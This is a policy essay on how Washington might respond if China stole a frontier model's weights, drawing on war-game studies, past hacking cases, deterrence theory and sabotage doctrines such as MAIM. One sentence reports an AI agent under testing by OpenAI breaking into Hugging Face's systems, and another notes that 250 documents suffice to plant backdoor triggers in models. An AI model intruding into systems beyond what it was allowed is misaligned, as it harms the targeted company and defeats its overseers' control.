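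After cyberattacks, 40.7% of cadets chose a response the study counts as escalation, compared with 5.0% after armed attacks. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, but much of it comes from how the study defines escalation. Physical force counts as escalation after a cyberattack but as proportional after an armed attack. A cadet who wanted to bomb the insurgents whatever they had done would therefore count as escalating only after a cyberattack.

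Sukin and Hedgecock checked for this problem by working out what would happen if cadets picked responses at random. The table gives the results for attacks by Iranian-sponsored insurgents.

| Attack and choice | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, cadets' choices | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Cyberattack, random choices | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Armed attack, cadets' choices | 43% | 48% | 9% |
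| Armed attack, random choices | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The cadets escalated more often than chance after the cyberattack and less often than chance after the armed attack, so the definition does not explain the whole result. But comparing their choices with chance cannot rule out the possibility that cadets preferred the same physical response in both cases.

The cadets' choices are easier to interpret than the escalation score. About a third wanted to answer a cyberattack with physical force, which counts against the idea that people keep cyber conflicts in cyberspace. But cadets were less likely to choose the most severe option, a physical attack on a state, after a cyberattack than after an armed one, by an estimated 7.7 percentage points (with a margin of error of about five points). Their overall preference for a military response over sanctions or diplomacy barely depended on whether the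 attack was cyber.

Using an intermediary also protected the state behind the attack. In the version where the Iranian army attacked, 27% of cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran. Only 7% did when the attackers were insurgents with known Iranian support, even though most cadets who read that version thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. After Salt Typhoon, Washington similarly sanctioned a contractor but not the MSS. If Beijing used a contractor to steal a model, it might also face a milder response, even if nobody believed its denials.

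The cadets' willingness to use force probably would not extend to a theft. Every version of the scenario included American military casualties, and 61.5% of the cadets agreed that anyone who kills Americans deserves to be killed. Sukin and Hedgecock also cite research that found cadets more hawkish than civilians. They score sanctions as de-escalation, which would include even the sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security that Washington reportedly shelved.

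### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future, describes the theft of a frontier model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In the story, China steals the weights of Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's credentials to enter the company's servers and quickly copy the weights in pieces. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, which has unmistakable signs of a state operation, and the company tells the White House.

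The President responds by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that will use the stolen model. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its AI computing to a heavily protected site that is cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. The White House also adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft.

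War games helped inform the story, but its events reflect a judgement about what might happen, so the President's choice does not show what players would do. That choice also departs from the public record, in which Washington has not answered a Chinese theft by sabotaging the company that benefited.

Two assumptions make retaliation more likely in the story. The first is that OpenBrain discovers the theft almost at once and the culprit is obvious. Hedgecock and Sukin found in 2023 that support for retaliation was highest under these conditions. The second is that American officials already regard AI as central to national power, so losing a model alarms them more than losing a fan blade design would. The story would be a worse guide to a theft discovered six months later, after the developer had released a better model.

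### From invented attacks to a real theft

The public does not decide how to respond to a theft, though a president may worry about looking weak to them. People may still accept a fairly mild response. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, Ryan Shandler argued in a 2025 article that people have trouble telling cyber operations apart, so leaders can satisfy demands for retaliation with a hack while backing away from a wider conflict. Public anger over a stolen model might therefore lead to a well-publicised but limited cyber operation.

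Nothing was at stake for the participants. Green did not depend on Purple for rare earths, and nobody in the Somali scenario had a summit with Iran to protect. Such concerns reportedly kept Washington from sanctioning the MSS, so leaving them out probably makes retaliation look more attractive than it would be in the White House. The results may also understate a president's willingness to escalate. Jensen and Valeriano suggest that few people escalated partly because they were facing the crisis for the first time. A president facing a stolen model would know about more than a decade of earlier thefts and might have less patience.

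These experiments tested responses to disruption rather than theft, and that difference is hard to allow for. Kreps and Schneider described attacks on infrastructure. The cadets read a definition of cyber conflict that mentioned destroying networks and cutting off communications, but not stealing secrets. Because a theft causes no immediate casualties, the experiments probably overstate support for answering one with force. But respondents might see a stolen model that is good at hacking as a weapon and want to act before China used it. To find out, researchers would have to keep the attacker and the certainty of attribution the same and vary only whether the hackers copied the weights or destroyed them.

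Players also know they are in a game. This could make them bolder, since nobody will die if they misjudge the enemy. It could also make officers more cautious, because a reckless move might embarrass them in front of colleagues. The effect could differ between groups, so there is no simple correction for it.

Most of these experiments also tell participants what the attackers did, even when they leave the culprit's identity in doubt. Real officials may have to guess what the attackers did. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) acknowledges that studies have found little link between cyberattacks and escalation, but warns that a state could mistake spying for attack preparations and strike first. If Chinese hackers entered an AI company's network during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might not know at first whether the intruders meant to copy the weights or disable the data centre.

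## Why the responses stayed legal and economic

Outside war games, American officials have answered Chinese theft mainly with legal and economic measures, though there is at least one public exception and there may be secret ones. Several explanations for this restraint are plausible, and they lead to different forecasts.

### The Houston consulate and the talk of cyberattacks

The clearest exception came on 21 July 2020, when the State Department gave China three days to close its Houston consulate. CNN (2020) reported that, according to a senior Justice Department official, consular staff had guided researchers at a Texas institution on what information to collect. Prosecutors could do little because consular officials have immunity. The official said the closure would disrupt the activity in Houston and deter other Chinese consulates.

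Stolen technology was only part of the reason for closing the Houston consulate. According to CNN, the idea of closing it arose that spring, after Chinese authorities refused to let American officials leave Wuhan with diplomatic pouches unless the pouches were searched first. The incident infuriated Secretary of State Pompeo. His deputy, Stephen Biegun, gave the Senate a longer list of grievances that also included the treatment of American diplomats and journalists (Axios' *U.S. orders China's Houston consulate to close* (2020)). The Intercept (2020) found that people who knew about past research-theft investigations in Houston were baffled by the claim that the consulate was at the centre of them. The closure is therefore weak evidence that theft alone would bring a diplomatic penalty of this size.

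Closing China's Houston consulate was still a serious step. The Heritage Foundation's *Closure of China’s Consulate in Houston Signals Continuing Decline in U.S.-China Relations* (2020) notes that governments usually just expel diplomats in espionage cases. The United States also lost its own consulate in Chengdu as a result, and with it a source of information about western China. A former senior intelligence official quoted in Axios' *How the U.S.-China consulate closures could impact espionage* (2020) said that losing one outpost would not deter Chinese spying in America.

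The United States may also have responded with cyberattacks that nobody has disclosed. In September 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, said the White House had "authorised offensive cyber operations" under a new policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *White House authorises ‘offensive cyber operations’ to deter foreign adversaries*. He linked the policy to Chinese theft of intellectual property, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Bolton* reported that the United States was going on the attack against Chinese hackers.

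The following June, Bolton said officials were looking at such operations "in the economic space, as well". CyberScoop, in *U.S. ramping up offensive cyber measures to stop economic attacks, Bolton says*, took this to mean that the operations had begun. But The Washington Times (2019) quotes him at the same event describing "preparatory work" on internal authorities, which suggests they had not got very far. The only disruptive operation against a Chinese thief to become public since then is the FBI's court-approved removal of malware.

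The United States has occasionally gone beyond legal and economic measures, but there is no public evidence that it has answered a Chinese theft of information with a cyberattack or military force.

### Four cases for comparison

Responses to the four other incidents below can help test the explanations. Two involved copying information, and the other two ended in American cyberattacks.

| Case | What happened | Known American response |
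|---|---|---|
| Personnel files, 2015 | Hackers, probably from Chinese intelligence, copied the records of about 22 million people | Better security; no formal accusation or sanctions at the time |
| Internet Research Agency, 2018 | A Russian company ran online influence campaigns aimed at American voters | A military operation cut off its internet access during the midterm elections |
| Iran, 2019 | Iran shot down an American drone; Washington also blamed it for attacks on oil tankers | A cyber strike on an Iranian intelligence group |
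| SolarWinds, 2020–21 | Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used software | Public attribution, sanctions and the expulsion of ten officials |

The cases differ in many ways besides the ones that matter here, so they can weaken an explanation more easily than confirm one.

### International law and American spying

International law has few rules on espionage, and the United States does a great deal of it. If these facts explain American restraint, Washington would leave political spying mostly unpunished and respond more harshly to commercial theft, which it says it does not commit.

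Even commercial theft is hard to call illegal under international law. Just Security's *U.S. Offensive Cyber Operations against Economic Cyber Intrusions* examines the rules that might apply. Copying data is not a use of force, and it does not breach the ban on intervention, which applies when one state coerces another over matters that are the other's to decide. The best remaining argument is that the hackers violate a country's sovereignty. Legal experts agree that an operation does so if it damages computer systems or interferes with a function that belongs to government, but they disagree about operations with lesser effects. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace.

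The law of countermeasures lets a country take an otherwise unlawful step against another only in response to an unlawful act by that country, and only to make it stop or make amends. If copying a company's files breaks no international rule, the theft cannot justify an otherwise unlawful cyberattack in return. Imposing sanctions and expelling diplomats generally need no such justification, because governments are mostly free to choose whom they do business with and which diplomats they admit.

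The law therefore favours the kinds of measures Washington chose, but it does not rule out every cyber operation. If it allows Chinese hackers to copy an American company's files, it also allows American hackers to copy files from China's Ministry of State Security.

The theft of personnel files from the Office of Personnel Management fits this explanation best. The files included fingerprints, health histories and financial details from applications for security clearances. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China "the leading suspect" but added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" (WGBH's *In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China* (2015)). In January 2017 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the theft was espionage, not an attack, and that people in glass houses should not throw rocks. Michael Hayden, a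 former head of the NSA, said he would have stolen the Chinese equivalent "in a heartbeat". A security official worried that if the United States indicted Chinese intelligence officers for the theft, China might indict NSA staff, according to a Washington Post report in SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*.

Clapper's argument did not satisfy Senator John McCain, who asked whether people should be able to steal from America "because we live in a glass house" (CyberScoop's *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal*). Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, objected on more practical grounds. He thought the arrest and expulsion of spies was an important deterrent during the Cold War, even though all the governments involved spied. Hackers who stay at home don't run those risks, so leaving them alone allows far more spying than Cold War customs did.

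SolarWinds is harder to reconcile with the explanation. It was mostly espionage too, and in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why it deserved punishment when the United States did the same. An official gave three reasons. The compromise was very broad, with more than 16,000 computer systems exposed. Hackers inside a network can switch from spying to disruption faster than its defenders can react. And private companies had to pay most of the cleanup costs.

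In 2014, by contrast, officials kept quiet after tracing an attempt to hack unclassified White House and State Department networks to hackers associated with the Russian government, which they regarded as traditional espionage. International law changed little between the two cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 penalties were also a response to Russian interference in the 2020 election. But the Treasury sanctioned six Russian technology companies specifically for supporting the intelligence services' hacking, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021). Espionage seems to go unpunished only while it stays within limits that American officials set for themselves.

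The argument that the United States held back because it does the same kind of spying also cannot explain its restraint over commercial theft. That argument applies to personnel files, but not to reactor designs or fan blades.

### Trade as a reason to hold back

The United States may punish theft mildly because harsher penalties could hurt its own trade. If so, officials would be most lenient when a trade deal is close, and tougher on countries that trade little with the United States. Officials reportedly dropped sanctions in both 2018 and 2025 to protect trade talks or a truce, which fits the first prediction.

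The response to SolarWinds fits the second explanation, since American trade with Russia was a small fraction of trade with China. The Treasury barred American banks from buying new bonds directly from Russia's central bank, finance ministry or national wealth fund. Earlier sanctions had not covered rouble bonds, which made up more than 80% of the government's debt. But officials delayed the ban for two months and exempted existing bonds to protect financial markets. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) called the measures a "modest expansion" of existing sanctions. Similar measures against Beijing would have been much more disruptive.

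The events of 2015 fit this explanation poorly. That summer, officials prepared sanctions against large Chinese companies over commercial theft, but the sanctions did not cover the theft of the personnel files. If trade had been their main concern, they would have hesitated more over sanctioning the companies, because that threatened more business. One official told The Washington Post that the government could still impose new sanctions on China and tell Beijing privately that the personnel files were part of the reason. Anyone counting responses to the theft would miss such a penalty.

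The Houston closure came six months after the Phase One trade deal, and neither government cancelled the deal over it. Officials can evidently punish China during a settlement if the penalty doesn't affect trade. Trade interests therefore best explain why officials dropped particular economic penalties, but not why there were no cyberattacks. In June 2019, when the trade war was well under way and there was less goodwill to protect, Bolton talked about striking back at economic theft, but no publicly known operation followed.

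### Fear of what an opponent could do in return

American officials may also have held back from cyberattacks because American networks are vulnerable to retaliation. If so, they would likely avoid attacking capable opponents and be bolder against weaker ones.

Clapper told the committee in January 2017 that this worried him. Americans try to be precise when they retaliate, he said, but they cannot know how the other side will respond, and other countries may be less careful. He also described the discussions after North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. A cyberattack in reply would have had to pass through another country's computers, which raised difficult legal questions, so the administration penalized North Korea in other ways.

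The cyberattack on Iran is consistent with fear of stronger opponents. Iran could do some harm, as its hackers had shown by attacking American banks and a casino company, but at the same hearing the head of the NSA, Admiral Michael Rogers, rated its capability as moderate. According to Segal, President Trump authorised the cyberattack himself. He had just called off airstrikes, so it was the milder of two options.

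The operation against the Internet Research Agency is harder to explain this way. Rogers had called Russia America's peer in cyberspace, yet the US military's Cyber Command attacked a Russian target. It also sent staff to Ukraine, Macedonia and Montenegro to study Russian activity and help defend local networks. The attack was narrow and brief, so fear of escalation may limit the size of an operation without preventing it. If so, officials could have approved something similar against a Chinese hacking contractor.

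Timing may matter as much as fear. The Russian company was active while Americans were voting, and American officials thought the Iranian group might help with more attacks on ships, so disrupting their computers could prevent further harm. But thieves usually have the files by the time investigators discover a theft. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the administration did not appear to have tried to corrupt or destroy the stolen personnel records.

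### Slow attribution and scattered harm

Identifying a hacker takes time. Clapper told senators in September 2015 that to link an intrusion to a country, officials needed evidence of where it came from, who was at the keyboard and who gave the orders (TaoSecurity, *Attribution*, 2015). The harm from industrial theft also builds up slowly across many companies, so there may never be a moment when the public demands action. This explanation predicts a strong response when officials identify the culprit quickly and the harm is large and obvious.

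The Sony case supports the prediction. The attack in late November 2014 destroyed many of the company's computers and released private information. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month, and President Obama ordered new sanctions in early January.

After the personnel files were stolen, officials seem to have lacked the will to blame China more than the proof. They told The Washington Post privately that forensic evidence left little doubt about China's responsibility. They kept quiet partly because a public case might have revealed how American spies had confirmed it. Clapper's caution that September, when he spoke of "differing degrees of confidence" about China's role, may have been partly diplomatic. The administration had already decided not to blame Beijing, and Xi had just completed his state visit. The harm was also concentrated in one agency, which had lost the records of 22 million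 people.

SolarWinds counts even more strongly against the second half of the explanation. The harm was spread across thousands of organisations, and the White House treated that as a reason to respond. It also attributed the hack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, with high confidence only four months after its discovery.

Doubt about the evidence can still prevent a penalty. On the day the SolarWinds sanctions were announced, American officials said they had only low to moderate confidence that Russian officers had encouraged attacks on American troops in Afghanistan. They raised the matter with Moscow but did not base any of the penalties on it. Killing soldiers is far worse than copying files, so the quality of the evidence clearly mattered. High confidence seems to be necessary for a public penalty, but the theft of the personnel files shows that it is not sufficient.

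### Answers the public cannot see

The visible responses may have been mild because the serious ones were secret. When officials announced the SolarWinds penalties against Russia, they said parts of the response "will remain unseen". Zachary Goldman, a former Treasury official, thought in 2015 that Washington might answer the personnel-file theft "outside the public eye" because it did not want to argue that states should never spy on each other (The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack*).

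If this is the main explanation, evidence should eventually come out through leaks, memoirs or Chinese complaints. The strike on Iran was reported within days and the operation against the Internet Research Agency within months, so a long series of disruptive attacks on Chinese hackers would probably have come to light too. American spying on those hackers is much easier to keep quiet and has very likely been extensive. But it would have happened without the thefts, so it is hard to count as a response.

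Secret action is also compatible with any of the other explanations. A president who fears for trade talks has good reason to prefer a response that neither government needs to acknowledge. But a secret penalty can warn only those who learn of it, and other governments that might copy China would see Washington doing very little.

### Threats of punishment or a continuous contest

Theorists disagree about whether stronger punishment would have helped. If a theft brings a benefit *B*, and the thief expects a penalty of cost *C* with probability *p*, deterrence by punishment works only when *pC* is greater than *B*. For example, if a stolen design is worth $1 billion and one theft in ten leads to a penalty, the penalty would have to cost the thief more than $10 billion.

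American policy has long followed the same reasoning. In September 2015 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that deterrence means convincing adversaries that they will lose more than they gain by attacking. But when Senator McCain asked what the policy was for another theft like that of the personnel files, Work could say only that the United States would respond at a time and place and in a manner of its choosing.

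Joseph Nye defended a broad form of deterrence in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). He argued that attribution is a matter of degree, that hacking can be punished by other means, such as sanctions, and that better defences, economic ties and norms can also discourage an attacker. Martin Libicki was more doubtful in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a RAND study of retaliation by cyberattack. He asked whether the victim could identify the attacker, threaten something the attacker valued, and do so repeatedly. Doing so repeatedly is hard because a cyberattack often reveals the flaw it uses, which the target can then fix.

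The hardest part of deterring theft by punishment is making the threat credible. Carrying out a threat also hurts the country that made it, so a thief can keep each theft too small to be worth punishing. Clapper warned in June 2015 that such hacking would continue until the United States could create both the "substance and psychology of deterrence" (Garamone, 2015, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*). Nye's side can point to the 2015 sanctions threat, which produced a promise from Xi, but that threat was unusually specific and Washington has seldom repeated it.

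Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett reject the whole approach in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but in cyberspace, they argue, networks are so connected that rivals are always in contact and there is always a new weakness to exploit. A state can gain a great deal by exploiting these weaknesses without threatening anyone or starting a war. Waiting to punish an attack leaves the initiative with the attacker, so a state becomes safer by acting first and continuously, for example by finding and exposing intruders' tools and disrupting the computers the intruders rely on. Both sides learn over time which actions the other will tolerate, so the contest can stay well below war.

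The Pentagon adopted similar ideas in 2018 under the names "persistent engagement" and "defending forward". The theory and the policy developed together, and Goldman worked at Cyber Command, so the policy's adoption is not independent evidence for the theory. The theory does explain some of the record well. It predicts many small disruptions and few dramatic reprisals, which fits the FBI's malware removals and the operation against the Internet Research Agency.

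The most serious problem with the policy is that Chinese hacking flourished while it was in force. Salt Typhoon, for example, went undiscovered for years. Supporters can answer that Cyber Command does not defend private telephone networks, and that matters might have been worse without its efforts. The second claim is almost impossible to test because most of the operations are secret. The theory also has little to offer after a single theft of lasting value, because later operations cannot take back what the thief has copied.

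### What would bring a stronger response

Each explanation implies conditions in which Washington would go further than usual.

| Main reason for restraint | When to expect a stronger response |
|---|---|
| Law and American spying | The hackers cause damage, break into systems indiscriminately, or steal for commercial gain |
| Trade interests | Talks have collapsed, or officials can find a penalty that leaves trade alone |
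| Fear of escalation | American networks are better protected, or a small and isolated target is available |
| Slow attribution and scattered harm | Officials have strong evidence early and can publish it, and the loss is large and easy to explain |
| Secret responses | Officials want other countries to notice, or a leak forces them to acknowledge what they did |

Persistence theory adds the condition that the hackers are still active. Officials can then hope to stop the hacking, as they did in 2018, instead of only punishing it.

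The conditions change at very different speeds. A trade truce can collapse in a week, and officials could soon afterwards impose a penalty they had shelved. Repairing thousands of weak networks takes years, so if fear of escalation is the main restraint, it will probably outlast several changes in relations with China. Officials partly control the evidence on attribution, because they can reveal a source if they think the case is important enough. In 2015 they decided that a case involving the records of 22 million people was not important enough to do so.

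## How far the record carries over to stolen model weights

Any forecast of how the United States would respond to the theft of a frontier model has to start from thefts of other things. The table compares eleven well-known Chinese cases. The first response means the first public accusation, charge or penalty from American officials. The delay runs from the start of the theft, as far as investigators have established it, except for distillation, where it runs from Anthropic's accusation in February 2026.

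| Case | First public response | Delay | Most severe measure known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 61398 | Indictment, May 2014 | Four years after the theft of reactor designs | Indictment |
| Personnel files | Intelligence chief calls China the leading suspect, June 2015 | About a year | None announced |
| APT10 | Charges and joint accusation, December 2018 | More than four years | Indictment; the EU later added sanctions |
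| Fujian Jinhua | Export blacklisting, October 2018 | About three years | Export blacklisting |
| Xu Yanjun | Charges, October 2018 | 19 months after the approach to GE's engineer | 20-year sentence, cut short by an exchange |
| Equifax | Indictment, February 2020 | Nearly three years | Indictment |
| Microsoft Exchange | Joint accusation, July 2021 | About six months | Extradition of one alleged hacker |
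| Salt Typhoon | FBI and CISA statement blaming China, autumn 2024 | About five years | Sanctions on one contractor |
| Treasury breach | Letter to Congress blaming Chinese state hackers, December 2024 | About three months | Sanctions and charges against one hacker |
| Linwei Ding | Charges, March 2024 | 22 months | Prison sentence; sanctions on his company and its alleged backers |
| Distillation | White House memorandum, April 2026 | Two months | Accusations and a threat of sanctions |

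The US response to distillation could easily have been harsher. A panel of government departments had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but by June the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

### An estimate from eleven cases

No public evidence shows that any of the eleven cases led to retaliation in kind or military force. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating a probability from a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no known instance of either response in eleven cases, the rule gives a 1/13 chance, or about 8%, that the next case leads to one.

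The rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the cases, every rate of retaliation from 0 to 100% was equally likely. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high rates, and using it instead halves the estimate to about 4%.

The record is compatible with Washington retaliating after one theft in five. If each case had an independent chance *p* of retaliation, the chance of seeing none in eleven cases would be (1 − *p*)¹¹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.24. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the retaliation rate is therefore about 24%.

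These figures are only illustrative, because the cases were not independent. The Treasury announced on the same day its sanctions over Salt Typhoon and over the breach of its own computers, and one trade truce bore on several of the later decisions. If the eleven cases carry only as much information as five independent ones, Laplace's rule gives 14% and the upper bound rises to 45%.

Secret responses could also change the estimate. One undisclosed cyberattack on a Chinese thief would raise it from 1/13 to 2/13, or about 15%, and two would raise it to 23%.

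The estimate also depends on which cases are counted. QOSHE's *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, cites researchers at Harvard and Berkeley who counted over 300 serious cases of Chinese hacking and technology theft between 1995 and 2024. If none of 300 incidents led to retaliation, the rule would give about a 0.3% chance of retaliation for the next one. That may be a fair estimate for an ordinary theft, but the rule treats the next case as similar to the earlier ones. The theft of a frontier model may be different, and adding more cases of stolen turbine software cannot show whether it is.

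### Delays and the life of a model

In the median case, Ding's, the first public response came 22 months after the theft began. A frontier model keeps its lead for much less time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones, and 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. At the usual pace, Washington would not respond publicly until after Chinese labs had matched the stolen model.

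The heavier penalties took even longer. The State Department sanctioned Ding's company and its alleged backers more than four years after he began copying, or about thirteen of Epoch AI's four-month gaps. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because PAIPA came into force only in January 2023. The department based its case on theft "on or after January 5, 2023", the Associated Press reports, but the sanctions still came three years and nine months after that date.

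The comparison is too pessimistic for a theft that the developer notices quickly, because much of the delay in the older cases came before anyone discovered the hackers. The Treasury breach, the Exchange hack and distillation are better guides to such a theft. Officials responded to those within two to six months, but they mostly began with accusations, which do little to stop anyone from using stolen weights.

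A stolen model can also stay useful after others overtake it. The thief could use it to generate unlimited training data, including the reasoning that developers hide from customers, without opening false accounts. A late penalty could still reduce some of these benefits if it made a successor harder for the thief to train.

### Whether weights are exceptional

The Foreign Affairs essay argues that the United States should stop treating such thefts as ordinary crime. It calls weights "the intelligence of a model" and urges Washington to declare large-scale theft of AI a strategic attack that would trigger sanctions, tighter export controls, prosecutions and, if necessary, disruption of the adversary's infrastructure. It also argues that weak responses in the past encouraged more theft.

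Lohn gave a better reason in his testimony to think that weights are different. He said that designs for the most advanced chipmaking machines are not enough to keep one running, because that also takes engineers' decades of experience. Running a model from its weights takes much less expertise. Lohn also pointed out that AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, so intruders looking for weights might also steal ways into many other networks.

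But technology theft has caused heavy commercial losses before. In 2011 the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel stole control software from American Superconductor, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and share value, according to the essay. The United States responded with a prosecution.

China may also want American weights less than Americans assume. Lohn called China's incentives for theft "mixed", although he thought the military uses of AI were strengthening them. He argued that American companies race to build the most capable system, while China tries to spread good-enough models as widely as possible. China blocks American AI services and, as of April, had bought none of the AI chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Lohn thought the Communist Party might fear relying on technology that a rival could cut off or that its designers could trigger remotely.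 Researchers have used just 250 documents to plant such triggers in models.

A developer cannot switch off stolen weights, so the thief need not fear being cut off. Hidden triggers in the model are a more serious concern, and a thief wary of them might use the model for hacking and research but keep it out of government systems.

Chinese and American leaders may also disagree about what is at stake. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a larger share of influential people in China seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all mental tasks. If so, Beijing might steal a model simply as a useful tool and be surprised when Washington treats the theft as a threat to the balance of power.

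*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes that threat most seriously. It was written by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country tried to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage its projects before it succeeded. They expect both sides to hold back, because a rival would rather risk war than be dominated and the leading country would rather slow down than fight. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

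Wildeford and Delaney make the best-developed criticism in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so it is unclear which step should provoke an attack. A government may not know how advanced its rival's AI is, and sabotage may fail. The rival can also threaten to escalate, as the United States did in 2018 when it said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, which would narrow the gap that is supposed to make sabotage necessary.

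A reader defending the paper in a comment on their article accepts that last point but says that stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between rivals. On that view, the theory mainly explains why China might steal a model. It does not clearly predict that the United States would retaliate, since a country that has only caught up is not about to dominate its rivals. That would change if China used thousands of copies of the model for automated AI research, which the same reader suggests as a red line. The United States would then have the motive for sabotage that the theory usually attributes to China.

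Two other papers examine whether such a standoff could last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side would need to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better protection for weights could have this effect, because many defences that stop thieves also stop saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence.

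The higher stakes are a reason to raise the 8% estimate, but nothing in the record shows by how much. If officials regarded the stolen model as a weapon, a 15% to 20% chance of publicly known retaliation in kind within two years seems reasonable, though that range is a judgement. The chance of military force is much lower.

### A copy on servers linked to the MSS

Suppose an American developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best unreleased model to servers that intelligence agencies link to China's Ministry of State Security. The trade truce still holds, and nobody has been hurt.

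The developer would spend the first week finding out what was stolen and closing the route the thieves used. It would probably call the FBI, but the law might not require it to. Lohn described the incident-reporting requirements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as generic. California's definition of an incident covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A publicly traded company would have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the breach was material, unless the Attorney General found that disclosure would endanger national security.

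Officials would also have to test the link to the MSS, because a server's address does not show who ordered the theft. In July 2026 the intruder at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned out to be an AI agent system that OpenAI was testing, not a state. Washington would therefore be unlikely to accuse Beijing publicly in the first week, though the news might leak. The government would more likely protest in private, warn other developers and search American servers for copies of the weights that the thieves had left on the way.

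A cyberattack would also be most useful that week. If the weights were still on one known server, deleting them might undo the theft, although nobody could rule out other copies. Past American operations against Russian and Iranian targets were similarly meant to stop further harm. But the intelligence agencies might prefer to watch the server and learn who used it. If the United States did attack, it would probably do so secretly, leaving no public record.

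Within six months, Washington and its closest allies would probably have publicly blamed the MSS. The first penalties would most likely fall on the contractor that ran the servers and on any private lab known to have received the model. Officials could prepare much harsher penalties and still shelve them to protect the truce, as they reportedly did with a plan to blacklist DeepSeek. The argument for a risky reprisal would also weaken as Chinese labs caught up and the American developer released a better model.

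Congress might act more forcefully against the AI company whose weights were stolen than against the thief. Lohn has urged legislators to demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before giving them public support, such as help with energy supplies or data-centre finance. A confirmed theft would make such a requirement much easier to pass.

Within two years, prosecutors would probably have charged several people who were still in China, and the State Department might have used PAIPA against a company. A trial would happen only if one of the accused travelled to a country willing to arrest him. Any much harsher penalty would probably come only after some other event, such as the collapse of the truce.

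### Changing one fact at a time

If an employee took the weights to a private Chinese lab, the response would be mainly a criminal case, and it could move quickly. Prosecutors charged Ding 22 months after his first upload but only two months after Google went to the FBI. He faced a fine of up to $5 million for each espionage count, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*. That is small compared with the value of a frontier model, so prison and sanctions would matter more. King & Spalding reads the first PAIPA case as a sign that the act can apply to foreign affiliates that benefit from a theft without taking part in it, so a lab's overseas subsidiaries could face sanctions too.

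Retaliation in kind would be less likely in this version, because there would be no state operation to answer. But the private buyer might not be the only one. The US Treasury Department describes Zhou Shuai, whom prosecutors charged in March 2025, as a broker who had sold stolen data and access to hacked networks since at least 2018. Someone like him could offer the same weights to both a lab and the MSS. An apparently private insider might also be working for the state. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* quotes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, as being "90% sure" that Chinese spies are inside them, but gives no evidence for the figure.

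If the thieves published the weights instead, officials would have better proof but fewer useful penalties. The developer could compare the published file with its own and show allies the match. But published weights "cannot be unreleased", as Fedasiuk (2026) writes of open models in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, so sanctions could only discourage the next theft. Criminals would also have the model at once. The House committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

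If the stolen weights were published, the most urgent task would be to fix software flaws before attackers used the model to find them. Lohn told the commission that AI can help write the fixes, but that installing them is the hard part. Some systems are difficult to restart, and a faulty update can crash the computers it was meant to protect. For at least the first few weeks, the American response might therefore focus more on limiting the damage than on punishment.

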